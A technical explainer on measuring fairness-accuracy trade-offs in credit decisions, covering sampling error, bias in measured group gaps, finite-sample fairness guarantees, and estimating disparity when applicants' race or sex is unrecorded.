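This is a strong argument that removing the attribute does not make a fairness-constrained rule neutral between groups, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of rule are equivalent. Under the postcode rule, two applicants with the same score and postcode have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and members of group A in postcode 1 benefit along with their neighbours. People who object to classifying applicants by race or sex therefore have a reason to prefer the blind rule, even though it is less accurate and treats more people inconsistently. The argument applies only to rules optimised for parity. A cut-off of 0.5 for everyone treats equal scores equally and leaves the 30-point gap in place.

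The legal position is less clear than the mathematics. Wilms and Heitz ask whether models that learn group thresholds without the attribute should count as discriminatory if explicit group thresholds do, and what that would mean for the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The question is pressing for LinearPost, which openly estimates group membership and uses the estimate in every decision. This is hard to distinguish from deliberately adopting a proxy. PF-SMG produces similar decisions without calculating a group probability. If the law depends on the decision-maker's intent, it could treat the two methods the same way, since in both cases someone chose to optimise for parity. If it depends on the inputs to each decision, PF-SMG is easier to defend, even when the same people get the loans.

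## Estimating the curve from a finite sample

The bank's table describes its applicants exactly, but a real bank has only a sample of the people who might apply. Another sample would give slightly different numbers, so the accuracy and the gap at every point of the curve are estimates. If the bank judges a rule on the same people it used to choose the rule, the rule looks better than it is. The bank can prevent this by choosing the rule on one part of the data and judging it on another. Random error from sampling remains, and the bank can only measure it and allow for it. We assume the bank has recorded everyone's group, so it can estimate the gap directly.

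### Training, tuning and testing on different people

The bank divides its records at random into three parts:

1. It trains the model on the first part and then leaves the scores unchanged.
2. It finds the thresholds for each permitted gap on the second part, the tuning sample.
3. It applies each rule to the third part, the test sample, and plots the accuracy and the gap that it measures there.

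Cruz and Hardt used 60% of their data for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They set thresholds for permitted gaps from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point, and plotted the accuracy and gap measured in the test sample. Plotting the permitted gap instead would be a mistake, because a rule with a gap of 5 percentage points in the tuning sample rarely has exactly that gap among new people.

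Suppose the bank skips the third step. It tunes for demographic parity on 1,000 applicants and reports the gap among the same 1,000, which is zero by construction. Among all potential applicants, the rule's gap would be about 2.4 points on average, in either direction. A fresh test sample of 1,000 would show a gap of about 3.5 points on average, because it adds its own sampling error.

The bank also has to decide which rules belong on the curve before it looks at the test sample. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), a study of post-processing for closed language models, describes one way to do this. The researchers keep the rules that no other rule dominates on the tuning data, interpolate between neighbouring rules, and only then measure them on the test data.

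A curve drawn like this can zigzag. The bank's middle rule, which has a gap of 15 points, is 1.2 points less accurate than its current rule, but it would appear more accurate in about one test sample in twenty. Deleting every rule that looks dominated on the test sample would remove the zigzags, but it would favor rules that scored well by chance.

### Choosing the best of many

The fewer people a bank uses to choose a cut-off, the more it tends to overestimate that cut-off's accuracy. Suppose half the members of a group repay and the model's scores don't help predict which ones, so any cut-off is right 50% of the time. The cut-off that works best on a sample of 25 members will appear to be right 64% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% for a sample of 1,000. Choosing separate cut-offs for many small groups is therefore much more prone to this error than choosing one for each of two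 large groups.

Choosing among models can make the estimates even more optimistic. Suppose the bank trains 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 70% and a true gap of 30 points, and any two of them give different decisions to one applicant in ten. If the bank picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample of 1,000, its measured accuracy will be about 71.8%. If the bank instead picks the model with the smallest gap on that sample, the measured gap will be about 26 points.

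Some differences between models are real, so a search can also find genuine improvements. These matter in American disparate impact cases, where a plaintiff can defeat a firm's defence by presenting an alternative that serves the business equally well with less disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested how much of the apparent gain remains on new data. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in acceptance rates on one sample, and measured its gap on another.

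On the Adult census data, the gap on the second sample was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average for the models in the search, depending on the type of model. Accuracy rose by more than a point for random forests and fell for logistic regression and decision trees. The German Credit data cover only 1,000 people, and the models had small gaps to begin with. No reduction there was statistically significant, and the chosen model had the smallest gap on the second sample in at most 1.8% of trials, little better than picking one of the 100 models at random. On Adult, the figure was between 30% and 73%. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, because a search in good faith often rejects such models.

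They also show that measurements on known data can never establish on their own that a rule will work on new people. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can accept exactly the people who repaid in one dataset and everyone in another, which gives it perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second. A court usually has no untouched data, so they argue that it should ask whether a proposed rule is likely to work on new people, partly by considering how complex the rule is.

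In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study when a firm can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The firm first sets the smallest expected improvement that would justify training another model. After each model, their algorithm computes an upper bound on the expected improvement from one more, and the firm stops when the bound falls below that minimum. The bound accounts for the firm seeing only measured gaps and using them to decide when to stop. On credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

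### Standard errors of the bank's numbers

Now treat the 1,000 applicants in the table as the bank's test sample. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. If the bank accepts shares $r_A$ and $r_B$ of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A}+\frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{600}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{400}} = 0.030.$$

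The same formula works for the error rates if $n_A$ and $n_B$ include only the people with the relevant outcome. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

| Current rule | Estimate | People who count | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| Demographic parity gap | 30.0 points | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 24.0 to 36.0 |
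| Equal opportunity gap | 21.9 points | 472 | 4.7 points | 12.6 to 31.2 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 25.4 points | 528 | 3.8 points | 18.1 to 32.8 |

The equal opportunity gap is the noisiest because only people who would repay count towards it, and group B has 148 of them. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, lowering them to one point would take about 9,250 applicants for the demographic parity gap and 22,400 for the equal opportunity gap.

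The bank can compare two rules more precisely than it can measure either one, as long as it tests both on the same people. The two ends of the demographic parity curve differ by 3 points of accuracy, and the rules at those ends make the same decision about 850 of the 1,000 applicants. Only the other 150 affect the difference, so its standard error is $\sqrt{(0.15-0.03^2)/1000}$, or 1.2 points. Testing each rule on its own sample of 1,000 would raise the standard error to 2.1 points, which is too large for the bank to be confident that parity lowers accuracy.

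Even when the rules are compared on the same people, the 95% interval for the lost accuracy runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. The middle rule loses 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.8, so its true loss could be close to zero. It clearly reduces the gap, by 15 points with a standard error of 1.8. Near the most accurate rule, where the bank changes few decisions and each change loses little accuracy, a test sample of this size gives much stronger evidence of the gain in fairness than of the loss of accuracy.

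### Why small gaps look larger than they are

Suppose a rule accepts 45% of each group in the population. In a sample of 600 people from one group and 400 from the other, the measured difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of 3.2 points and averages zero. The gap is the absolute value of this difference, so it averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard error, or 2.6 points. On average, a rule with no true gap therefore appears on the plot at 2.6 points, and a rule with a true gap of 3 points appears at about 3.6. At a true gap of 10 points the bias is negligible, because the measured difference almost never has the wrong sign.

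The equalized odds gap is more biased because it takes the larger of two absolute differences. The bank's exact equalized odds rule has a true gap of zero, but its measured gap would average about 4.8 points in a test sample of 1,000. The next corner of that curve has a true gap of 3.8 points, so a test sample of this size would be too small to confirm that moving from there to zero had reduced the gap.

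With two groups, the square of the measured gap is too large, on average, by the square of its standard error, so the bank can subtract the squared standard error. If the measured gap is 5 points and its standard error is 3.2, the corrected square is 25 − 10.2 = 14.8, which gives a gap of 3.8 points. With the same standard error, a measured gap of 3 points gives a negative number, which the bank would report as zero.

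### Many small groups

The bias grows quickly with the number of groups, because the largest gap is between the highest and lowest measured rates, and chance tends to push these further apart as groups are added. The next table shows the largest gap the bank would measure on average if it divided 1,000 applicants into equal-sized groups and the true acceptance rate were 45% in all of them.

| Groups | People in each | Average measured gap |
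|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 15.3 points |
| 20 | 50 | 26.3 points |

A rule that treats 20 groups identically would look almost as unequal as the bank's current rule does with two groups. If disparity by sex differs from disparity by age band, or by combinations of race, sex and age, the difference may therefore reflect the number of groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of the differences between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In simulations with about 5,000 people in 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer may therefore give up accuracy to fix a disparity that barely exists. Dropping the small groups from the analysis reduces the overstatement but excludes people who may already be marginalised.

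For most of the six measures no simple formula gives the size of the bias, but for the variance of the groups' rates one does. If $Y_k$ is the measured rate of group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true rate, $\sigma_k$ the standard error and $K$ the number of groups, then

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac1K\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the last term, a correction William Cochran proposed in 1954. With two groups, this is the same as subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap.

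Uncertainty intervals need a further correction. They are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed people and recalculates the statistic each time. The observed rates already contain sampling error and resampling adds more, so the variance of a resampled rate is about $2\mu_k(1-\mu_k)/n_k$ instead of $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)/n_k$. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the single correction from each bootstrap estimate. In simulations with 100 groups whose sizes and true rates both varied, 95% intervals contained the true variance 10% of the time without a correction, 60% with the single correction and 93% with the double correction. When all the groups had the same true rate, the intervals with no correction or the single correction never contained the true value.

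They then trained a model on Adult and compared its true positive rates across five races and eight age bands. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both characteristics, which suggested real differences, but the corrected intervals included it. The model may still have treated the groups unequally. The oldest band contained 0.1% of the test data, and a large difference could go unnoticed with so few people.

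The correction applies to the variance, not to the largest gap, which most trade-off curves plot. A bank with many groups could plot the square root of the corrected variance instead. If it keeps the largest gap, it can at least show next to the curve the largest gap a perfectly equal rule would produce with the same group sizes, as in the table above.

### Intervals for one point and for the whole curve

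The normal approximation, used so far, puts the bank's accuracy within 2.8 points of the measured 70.0% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the data except that the people are independent draws from the same population, gives 4.3 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2\times1000}} = 0.043.$$

For the demographic parity gap, the normal approximation gives 6.0 points and Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.8. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it allows for the worst case, a rate of 50%, and holds at any sample size. Sharma and colleagues use the inequality to find how many people an estimate needs. Measuring accuracy to within one point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 people by Hoeffding's inequality and about 8,100 by the normal approximation.

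For samples in the hundreds, the normal approximation is usually good enough, but it fails for very small groups. If a group has eight members who would repay and the bank accepts all of them, the estimated standard error of the true positive rate is zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. Hoeffding's interval for the same group is valid, but it extends 48 percentage points on each side of the estimate, which is too wide to be useful.

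For accuracy, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the normal approximation, and it also works for statistics whose intervals have no convenient formula, such as the equalized odds gap. But the ordinary bootstrap interval for an absolute gap almost never includes zero, because hardly any resample has a gap of exactly zero. With two groups, the bank can avoid this by bootstrapping the signed difference.

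Cruz and Hardt drew 95% intervals around their curves by resampling the test data. Such intervals reflect the uncertainty in evaluating a fixed set of rules on the test sample, but not the variation that would come from a different tuning sample. To include that variation, the bank would have to resample the tuning data as well and set the thresholds again each time.

These intervals apply to one point at a time. With three corners on the curve, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true value could be as high as 15%. This matters if the bank inspects the whole curve and then picks the point it likes best. The simplest remedy is to use 98.3% intervals, so that the chances of a miss add up to at most 5%. This widens the accuracy intervals from 2.8 to about 3.5 points. Points between two corners need no further correction, because their accuracy and signed gap are weighted averages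 of those at the corners.

If the scores take thousands of values, the curve has thousands of corners. Adjusting each interval separately would make them wider than necessary, because neighbouring rules make nearly the same errors. The bank can use the bootstrap instead. In each resample, it records the largest error anywhere on the curve, measured in standard errors. It then uses the 95th percentile of these largest errors in place of 1.96 at every point.

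The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band without resampling. It bounds the error in the measured share of a group above every cut-off at once, and the bound is no wider than Hoeffding's for a single cut-off. At the bank, the band is 6.0 points on each side for group A and 7.4 for group B, so the gap for any pair of cut-offs is within 13.4 points of its measured value. That margin is wide, but it holds even if the bank chooses the cut-offs using the same data. Fallah and colleagues derive bounds that hold along a whole frontier for a harder problem, in which the designer must also learn the model from limited data.

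### Guaranteeing a limit on the gap

A regulator may want the probability that the true gap exceeds $\alpha$ to be at most some small $\delta$. If the bank tunes its rule so that the gap in the tuning sample is exactly $\alpha$, the true gap exceeds $\alpha$ about half the time, so the bank has to aim for a sample gap below $\alpha$.

Suppose the limit is a demographic parity gap of 10 points, $\delta$ is 5%, and the tuning sample has 1,000 people. By the normal approximation, the bank needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or about 5 points, so it tunes for a gap of 5 points. If it may use group membership, accuracy falls from 68.2% to 67.6%. If it may use only the score and the postcode, accuracy falls from 66.7% to 65.3%, because each point cut from the gap lowers accuracy more under that rule. With 10,000 people in the tuning sample, the margin is 1.6 points and the attribute-aware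 rule loses 0.2 points of accuracy.

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, replace the approximation with an exact argument about ranks. Take equal opportunity, and suppose the bank sets group B's cut-off at the 44th lowest score among the 148 group B repayers in its tuning sample. For any model whose scores do not tie, the true share of repayers below that cut-off averages 44/149, or 29.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The full distribution is known too (it is a beta distribution), whatever the population looks like. The algorithm uses it in three steps:

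1. It ranks the tuning scores within each combination of group and outcome.
2. For each candidate pair of cut-offs, it computes an upper bound on the probability that the true gap exceeds $\alpha$, and keeps the pairs for which the bound is at most $\delta$.
3. Among those pairs, it picks the one with the lowest estimated error.

Some pair is certain to qualify if each group has at least $\log(\delta/2)/\log(1-\alpha)$ repayers, which is 72 when the limit $\alpha$ is 5 points and $\delta$ is 5%. For the same guarantee, demographic parity requires 72 people in each group, whether or not they repay, and equalized odds requires 86 in each of the four combinations of group and outcome.

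These minimums are misleadingly small. With 72 repayers per group, the pair guaranteed to qualify sets each group's cut-off at the highest score among its repayers, so the bank refuses nearly everyone. To accept about 70% of repayers in both groups and keep the true gap within 5 points with 95% probability, the bank would need roughly 3,200 tuning applicants, including 470 group B repayers. Step 3 also reintroduces selection optimism, because the bank picks the best of many qualifying pairs. Li and colleagues handle this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the minimum rises from 72 to 162 repayers per group.

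They compared FaiREE with FairBayes, Zeng and colleagues' plug-in rule, on 1,000 simulated people with features prone to extreme values. The gap columns show the 95th percentile of the equal opportunity gap across repetitions.

| Permitted gap | FairBayes: gap | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: gap | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 26.5 points | 66.3% | 7.3 points | 62.1% |
| 12 points | 29.7 points | 65.6% | 11.5 points | 65.7% |
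| 16 points | 31.6 points | 64.6% | 15.7 points | 66.9% |

Under the tightest limit, FaiREE's guarantee lowered accuracy by 4.2 points relative to FairBayes, but FairBayes far exceeded that limit. Under the loosest limit, FaiREE was more accurate, probably because FairBayes relies on accurate scores, and scores learned from so few people with such features are poor. On Adult, where the data are plentiful, FaiREE's accuracy under equal opportunity was within 0.2 points of FairBayes's. When Li and colleagues required equalized odds on the same data, FaiREE's accuracy was 84.5% with a limit of 10 points but 51.2% with a limit of 7.

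*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) uses a safety margin instead of ranks, and its method also covers attribute-blind rules. Hou and Zhang increase $\lambda$ until the gap in the tuning sample falls to $\alpha$ minus the margin. Because they choose $\lambda$ from the data, the margin has to cover the estimation error at every value of $\lambda$ at once, and they prove one that does. Its constants are so large that, for equal opportunity at the bank, the margin is 26, although no gap can exceed 1. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 50 million repayers in each group. For attribute-aware thresholds, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of 20 points on the bank's data.

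Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the tightest margin, and their experiments use a smaller one, $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n_Y}$, where $n_Y$ is the number of people with the outcome. The proof does not cover this margin, so the experiments test a heuristic more than the theorem. In a simulation with 1,000 tuning samples, the margin is about 7 points, so under a limit of 8 points the method aims for a gap of about 1 point. In 95% of repetitions, the gap stayed below 7.8 points when the rule could use the group and below 9.1 when it could not. For a plug-in rule without a margin, the corresponding figures were 25.2 and 20.2 points. The margin raised the error rate by 0.4 points when the rule could use the group and by 4 points when it could not.

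On the Adult dataset, with 16,000 people in the tuning sample and a 4-point limit on the gap, the margin raised the error rate by only about 0.1 points. The 95th percentile of the gap was about 6 points with the margin, so the method exceeded the limit more often than intended, although some of the excess is probably noise in the test measurement. For the plug-in rule, the 95th percentile was above 11 points.

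Their theory explains why blind rules lose more accuracy for the same assurance. The lost accuracy includes a term equal to the margin multiplied by $\lambda$, the rate at which accuracy falls as the fairness limit tightens. For equal opportunity, $\lambda$ stays below 1 however tight the limit if the rule uses group membership. A blind rule's $\lambda$ can grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, because the features may contain little information about the group, and errors in predicting the group add a further loss.

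Hou and Zhang also prove that if the fairness limit $\alpha$ is smaller than roughly the estimation error, any method guaranteed to meet it will, for some populations, lose an amount of accuracy that does not shrink as the sample grows. The drop to 51.2% on Adult looks like an example. The only remedies are a larger $\alpha$ or more data on the people who count towards the gap.

Stricter definitions of fairness need even more data. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) post-process numerical predictions, such as a student's grade, so that the groups have the same distribution of predictions at every level of ability. They have to divide the tuning sample into narrow bands of ability and correct the predictions within each band. Their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes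 about eight times as many people.

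## Estimating disparity when group membership is missing from the data

So far, the bank has known every applicant's group. Many lenders don't, because the law forbids them to ask or because applicants decline to answer. They can still measure a rule's accuracy, which depends only on decisions and outcomes. But the disparity depends on group membership, so the horizontal position of every point on the trade-off curve becomes uncertain.

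### Which records include the group

How much of the curve the bank can still draw depends on where it has the group on file.

| Records that include the group | What the bank can plot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | The curve for blind rules, using a model that predicts the group | The gaps are only as good as the predicted probabilities |
| Tuning sample only | Rules for any permitted gap | No check on new people, unless the bank splits the sample |
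| Test sample only | The accuracy and gap of rules it already has | Nothing to set thresholds with, unless the bank splits the sample |
| A small random subsample | Every point, with wide error bars | Few people from the smaller group |
| A separate dataset that shares some features | Accuracy as usual, the gap as a range | The range may include zero |
| No records | Accuracy only | No gap at all |

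If the bank won't know a new applicant's group when it decides, it can use only blind rules, even if its past records include group membership.

In the first case, the bank can use a method such as LinearPost. But the bank would use the same group probabilities to set the rule and to calculate the reported gap, so it cannot detect errors in the probabilities from that gap.

In the last case, some methods drop the comparison between named groups and try to improve results for whoever does worst. In their survey of methods for missing group data, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that in classification the worst-off people may just be the ones the model gets wrong, in which case these methods focus on outliers. A curve drawn this way also has a different horizontal axis and does not show disparities by race or sex.

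### What the law lets a lender record

In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. According to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, the ban covers credit cards, car loans and student loans, and makes it harder for regulators and lenders' own compliance staff to audit lending. Mortgages are the main exception. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act provides for the collection of race and ethnicity from mortgage applicants, and Regulation B itself requires lenders to ask when someone wants to buy or refinance a main home. Lenders may also ask to test their own compliance, provided they tell applicants that answering is optional and that the lender is not allowed to hold the answer against them.

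The 2026 changes to Regulation B do not appear to change this ban, judging by the litigation over them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists three changes: the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower prohibition on discouraging applicants, and limits on special purpose credit programs. The limits on those programs do close one route to the data, because a lender could ask about race or sex where a program's eligibility depended on it. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, the second against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

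In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Sex and age are not on that list, so a European lender can usually record them. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to process the restricted data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. It must also limit access, keep the data from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias.

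In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this allowance to other AI systems and to organisations that use a system someone else built. Parliament approved a package of amendments simplifying the Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press notice, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The original clause covers only providers, so a lender that buys its model from a supplier should check the adopted wording before collecting data on group membership.

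### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American auditors who lack the data usually fall back on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, taken from the census, and updates it with the share of each racial group that lives in the applicant's area:

$$P(g \mid \text{surname}, \text{area}) = \frac{P(g \mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{area} \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h \mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{area} \mid h)}.$$

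Suppose 20% of the people with a particular surname belong to group B. As before, three quarters of group B and one quarter of group A live in postcode 1. An applicant with that surname then has a 43% chance of belonging to group B if they live in postcode 1, and an 8% chance if they live in postcode 2. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

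Kallus and colleagues report that BISG is widely used in health care and finance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. In earlier tests on mortgage data, where the true race is known, imputed race tended to overstate the disparity.

An auditor can turn the probabilities into a gap in two ways. The postcode alone, without surnames, is enough to show the difference. The figures under the bank's current rule are as follows.

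| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Of whom group A | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Of whom group B | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Accepted | 180 | 300 | 480 |

If the auditor assigns each person to their more likely group, the estimated gap is the difference between the two postcodes' acceptance rates, 14.5 points. If the auditor assigns a group only when its probability is at least 80%, everyone in postcode 2 counts as group A but nobody counts as group B, so the auditor cannot estimate a gap. Published estimates can depend heavily on this cut-off.

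Weighting avoids the cut-off. Each accepted person in postcode 1 counts as one third of an acceptance for group A and two thirds for group B, and each accepted person in postcode 2 counts as nine elevenths for group A and two elevenths for group B. Group A then has 305.5 acceptances out of 600 and group B has 174.5 out of 400, a gap of 7.3 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 30 points.

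The weighted estimate is too low because it spreads each postcode's acceptances evenly over its residents, although the bank accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B in both postcodes. Weighting measures only the part of the gap that comes from the groups living in different places. The estimate would be exact if decisions were unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy values. Kallus and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a surname and an address, which cannot capture everything that links a loan decision to race.

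### How far apart the possible gaps are

Suppose the bank has one dataset with the decision on each applicant and their postcode, and another with the number of people from each group in each postcode, but cannot match individuals across the two. How large could the gap be?

Let $k$ be the number of accepted people in group A. The other $480-k$ accepted people are in group B, so the signed gap is

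$$\gamma = \frac{k}{600} - \frac{480-k}{400} = \frac{k}{240} - 1.2.$$

The data limit $k$ separately in each postcode. Postcode 1 has 150 members of group A and 300 of group B, so its 180 accepted people could include anywhere from 0 to 150 members of group A. In postcode 2, at most 100 of the 300 accepted people can be in group B, so between 200 and 300 are in group A. Over both postcodes, $k$ therefore lies between 200 and 450, and the gap lies between −36.7 and +67.5 points. The true value of $k$, 360, gives a gap of 30 points.

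The general form is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. If an area has $n$ applicants, of whom $a$ belong to group A and $m$ receive a loan, the number $k$ of group A members who receive one satisfies

$$\max(0,\ a + m - n) \ \le\ k \ \le\ \min(a,\ m).$$

Every gap in the range is consistent with both datasets. A bank with a million applicants in the same proportions would get the same range, so this uncertainty, unlike sampling error, does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Kallus and colleagues prove that demographic parity gaps are undetermined in this way whenever, for some part of the population, the proxies leave both the group and the decision uncertain. They prove the corresponding result for gaps in error rates and show that their bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

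The range for the equal opportunity gap is wider still. Even if the bank knew which refused applicants would have repaid, the postcode data would be consistent with any gap from −58.3 to +100 points. The gap would be +100 points if every repayer the bank accepted belonged to group A and every repayer it refused belonged to group B. The true gap is 21.9 points.

The two datasets must also come from populations with the same share of each group at each value of the proxy. Census figures describe residents, but the bank needs the shares among its applicants. If members of group B apply less often than their neighbours, the census share for their postcode is too high and the whole range shifts.

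### What narrows the range

A proxy that predicts group membership more accurately helps most directly. The next table shows the range for the current rule under different amounts of information.

| What the bank knows | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of each group | −86.7 points | 80.0 points |
| Postcodes, with 75% of group B and 25% of group A in postcode 1 | −36.7 points | 67.5 points |
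| Postcodes, with 90% of group B and 10% of group A in postcode 1 | 3.3 points | 45.0 points |

With the more segregated postcodes, the bank can say that group A is ahead, though hardly by how much.

Proxies that predict the decision also work, and a bank auditing its own model can often use them. If the separate dataset contains the group and every feature the model uses, the bank can score those people, apply its decision rule and get a single estimate of the gap instead of a range. Public datasets that record race seldom include credit history, so auditors end up using postcodes and surnames.

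If the bank also assumes that, in each postcode, it accepts members of group A at least as often as members of group B, the lowest possible gap rises from −36.7 points to the weighted estimate of 7.3. The bank cannot confirm this assumption from the data, so it has to defend it on other grounds. When the proxy is a number such as income, Kallus and colleagues use a milder assumption that people with similar incomes and the same decision have similar probabilities of belonging to each group.

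They tested the method on two problems where the true group is known. The first used American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 by White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. A random sample of 14,903 applications, with race removed, served as the lender's data, and the full set of records served as the separate dataset. The proxies were county, income, or both. All the ranges contained the true disparity, but they were wide, and none of the comparisons of one race with the rest could exclude a gap of zero at the 5% level. Income alone gave the widest range, and adding it to county barely narrowed the range. With the assumption about similar incomes, it was possible to conclude from income alone that White applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but not how much higher. The public records contain no surnames,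 so this did not test BISG itself. Sample size accounted for very little of the uncertainty.

The second problem was dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues took 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients with a known correct dose and trained a linear regression to recommend a high dose (more than 35 mg a week) or a low one. They then tested whether patients who needed a high dose were equally likely to get that recommendation in each group. The proxies were two genes that affect the dose and differ in frequency between races, the patient's other medicines, or both. With the genes alone, the range showed clearly that the regression was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one. With both proxies, it also showed, at the 95% confidence level, that Black patients who needed a high dose were more likely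 to get the recommendation than the other patients combined. The direction of the difference between White and Black patients stayed uncertain throughout.

The contrast suggests that bounds are useful where the proxies are nearly as good as the real attribute. A county does not come close.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, measured the width of these ranges in 25,000 invented cases. Each case had three yes-or-no variables, such as savings, occupation and ethnicity. One dataset recorded savings and occupation, the other recorded occupation and ethnicity, and a made-up classifier used savings and occupation. For each case they listed up to 10,000 joint distributions that fitted the data and computed the demographic parity gap under each. The range always contained the true gap. This is expected when the two datasets agree, because the true distribution then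 fits the data, but it also happened when they disagreed about how common each occupation was. The ranges were 57 points wide on average.

They also suggest using the average over all the fitting distributions as an estimate. Its mean error was only −0.2 points, but the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, and the mean was probably small largely because of the random way they generated the cases. There is no reason to expect a real lender's gap to be near the middle of its range. At the bank this average would be 15.4 points, half the true figure.

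On real data reduced to three variables, the range was sometimes enough to show a large disparity. For the Adult census data, every possible ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's was below 0.8, so an auditor could report the disparity without seeing anyone's sex. Ramineni and colleagues also tested the assumption that underlies weighting, using the full set of categories. The estimated ratio was off by 0.047 on Adult and by less than 0.001 on the COMPAS reoffending data. The assumption can therefore hold well in one dataset and less well in another, and an auditor without group labels cannot tell which case applies.

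### Recording the group of a few people

The bank can remove most of this uncertainty by finding out the group of 100 applicants chosen at random. About 60 will belong to group A and 40 to group B, so the standard error of the measured gap is 9.6 points, compared with 3.0 if the bank knew the group of all 1,000. The 95% interval is wide, from about 11 to 49 points, but it excludes zero and is little more than a third as wide as the range from the postcodes of all 1,000 applicants. Sampling 400 applicants would reduce the standard error to 4.8 points.

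The sample has to be chosen at random. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta, and people who volunteer their group membership may differ from those who don't. Suppose the bank asks people for their group after it has made its decisions, and refused members of group B are half as likely to answer as everyone else. Group B's acceptance rate then appears to be 46% instead of 30%, and the gap appears to be 14 points however many people the bank asks.

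The bank can also combine the 100 labels with the postcodes and decisions it has for everyone. It can't determine the gap from the postcode data alone because it doesn't know what share of the accepted people in each postcode belong to group A, but it can estimate that share from the labelled people. If it estimates the share separately for accepted and refused applicants in each postcode, and multiplies each estimate by the known number of such applicants, the standard error falls from 9.6 to about 8.6 points. The gain is small because postcode is a weak predictor of group.

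An appendix by Taufiq and colleagues works with predicted labels instead of shares. Someone first trains a model to predict the group. The method then has three steps:

1. On the small labelled sample, compute the gap twice, once with the true groups and once with the predicted ones, and take the difference. Repeat this on many bootstrap resamples to get an interval for the difference.
2. On the large unlabelled sample, compute the gap between the predicted groups, with its own interval.
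3. Add the two intervals together.

In the first step, the bootstrap computes both gaps from the same resampled people, so if the predictions are nearly always right, the difference between the gaps is close to zero in every resample and its interval is narrow. Separate intervals for the two gaps would be wide even if the predictions were perfect.

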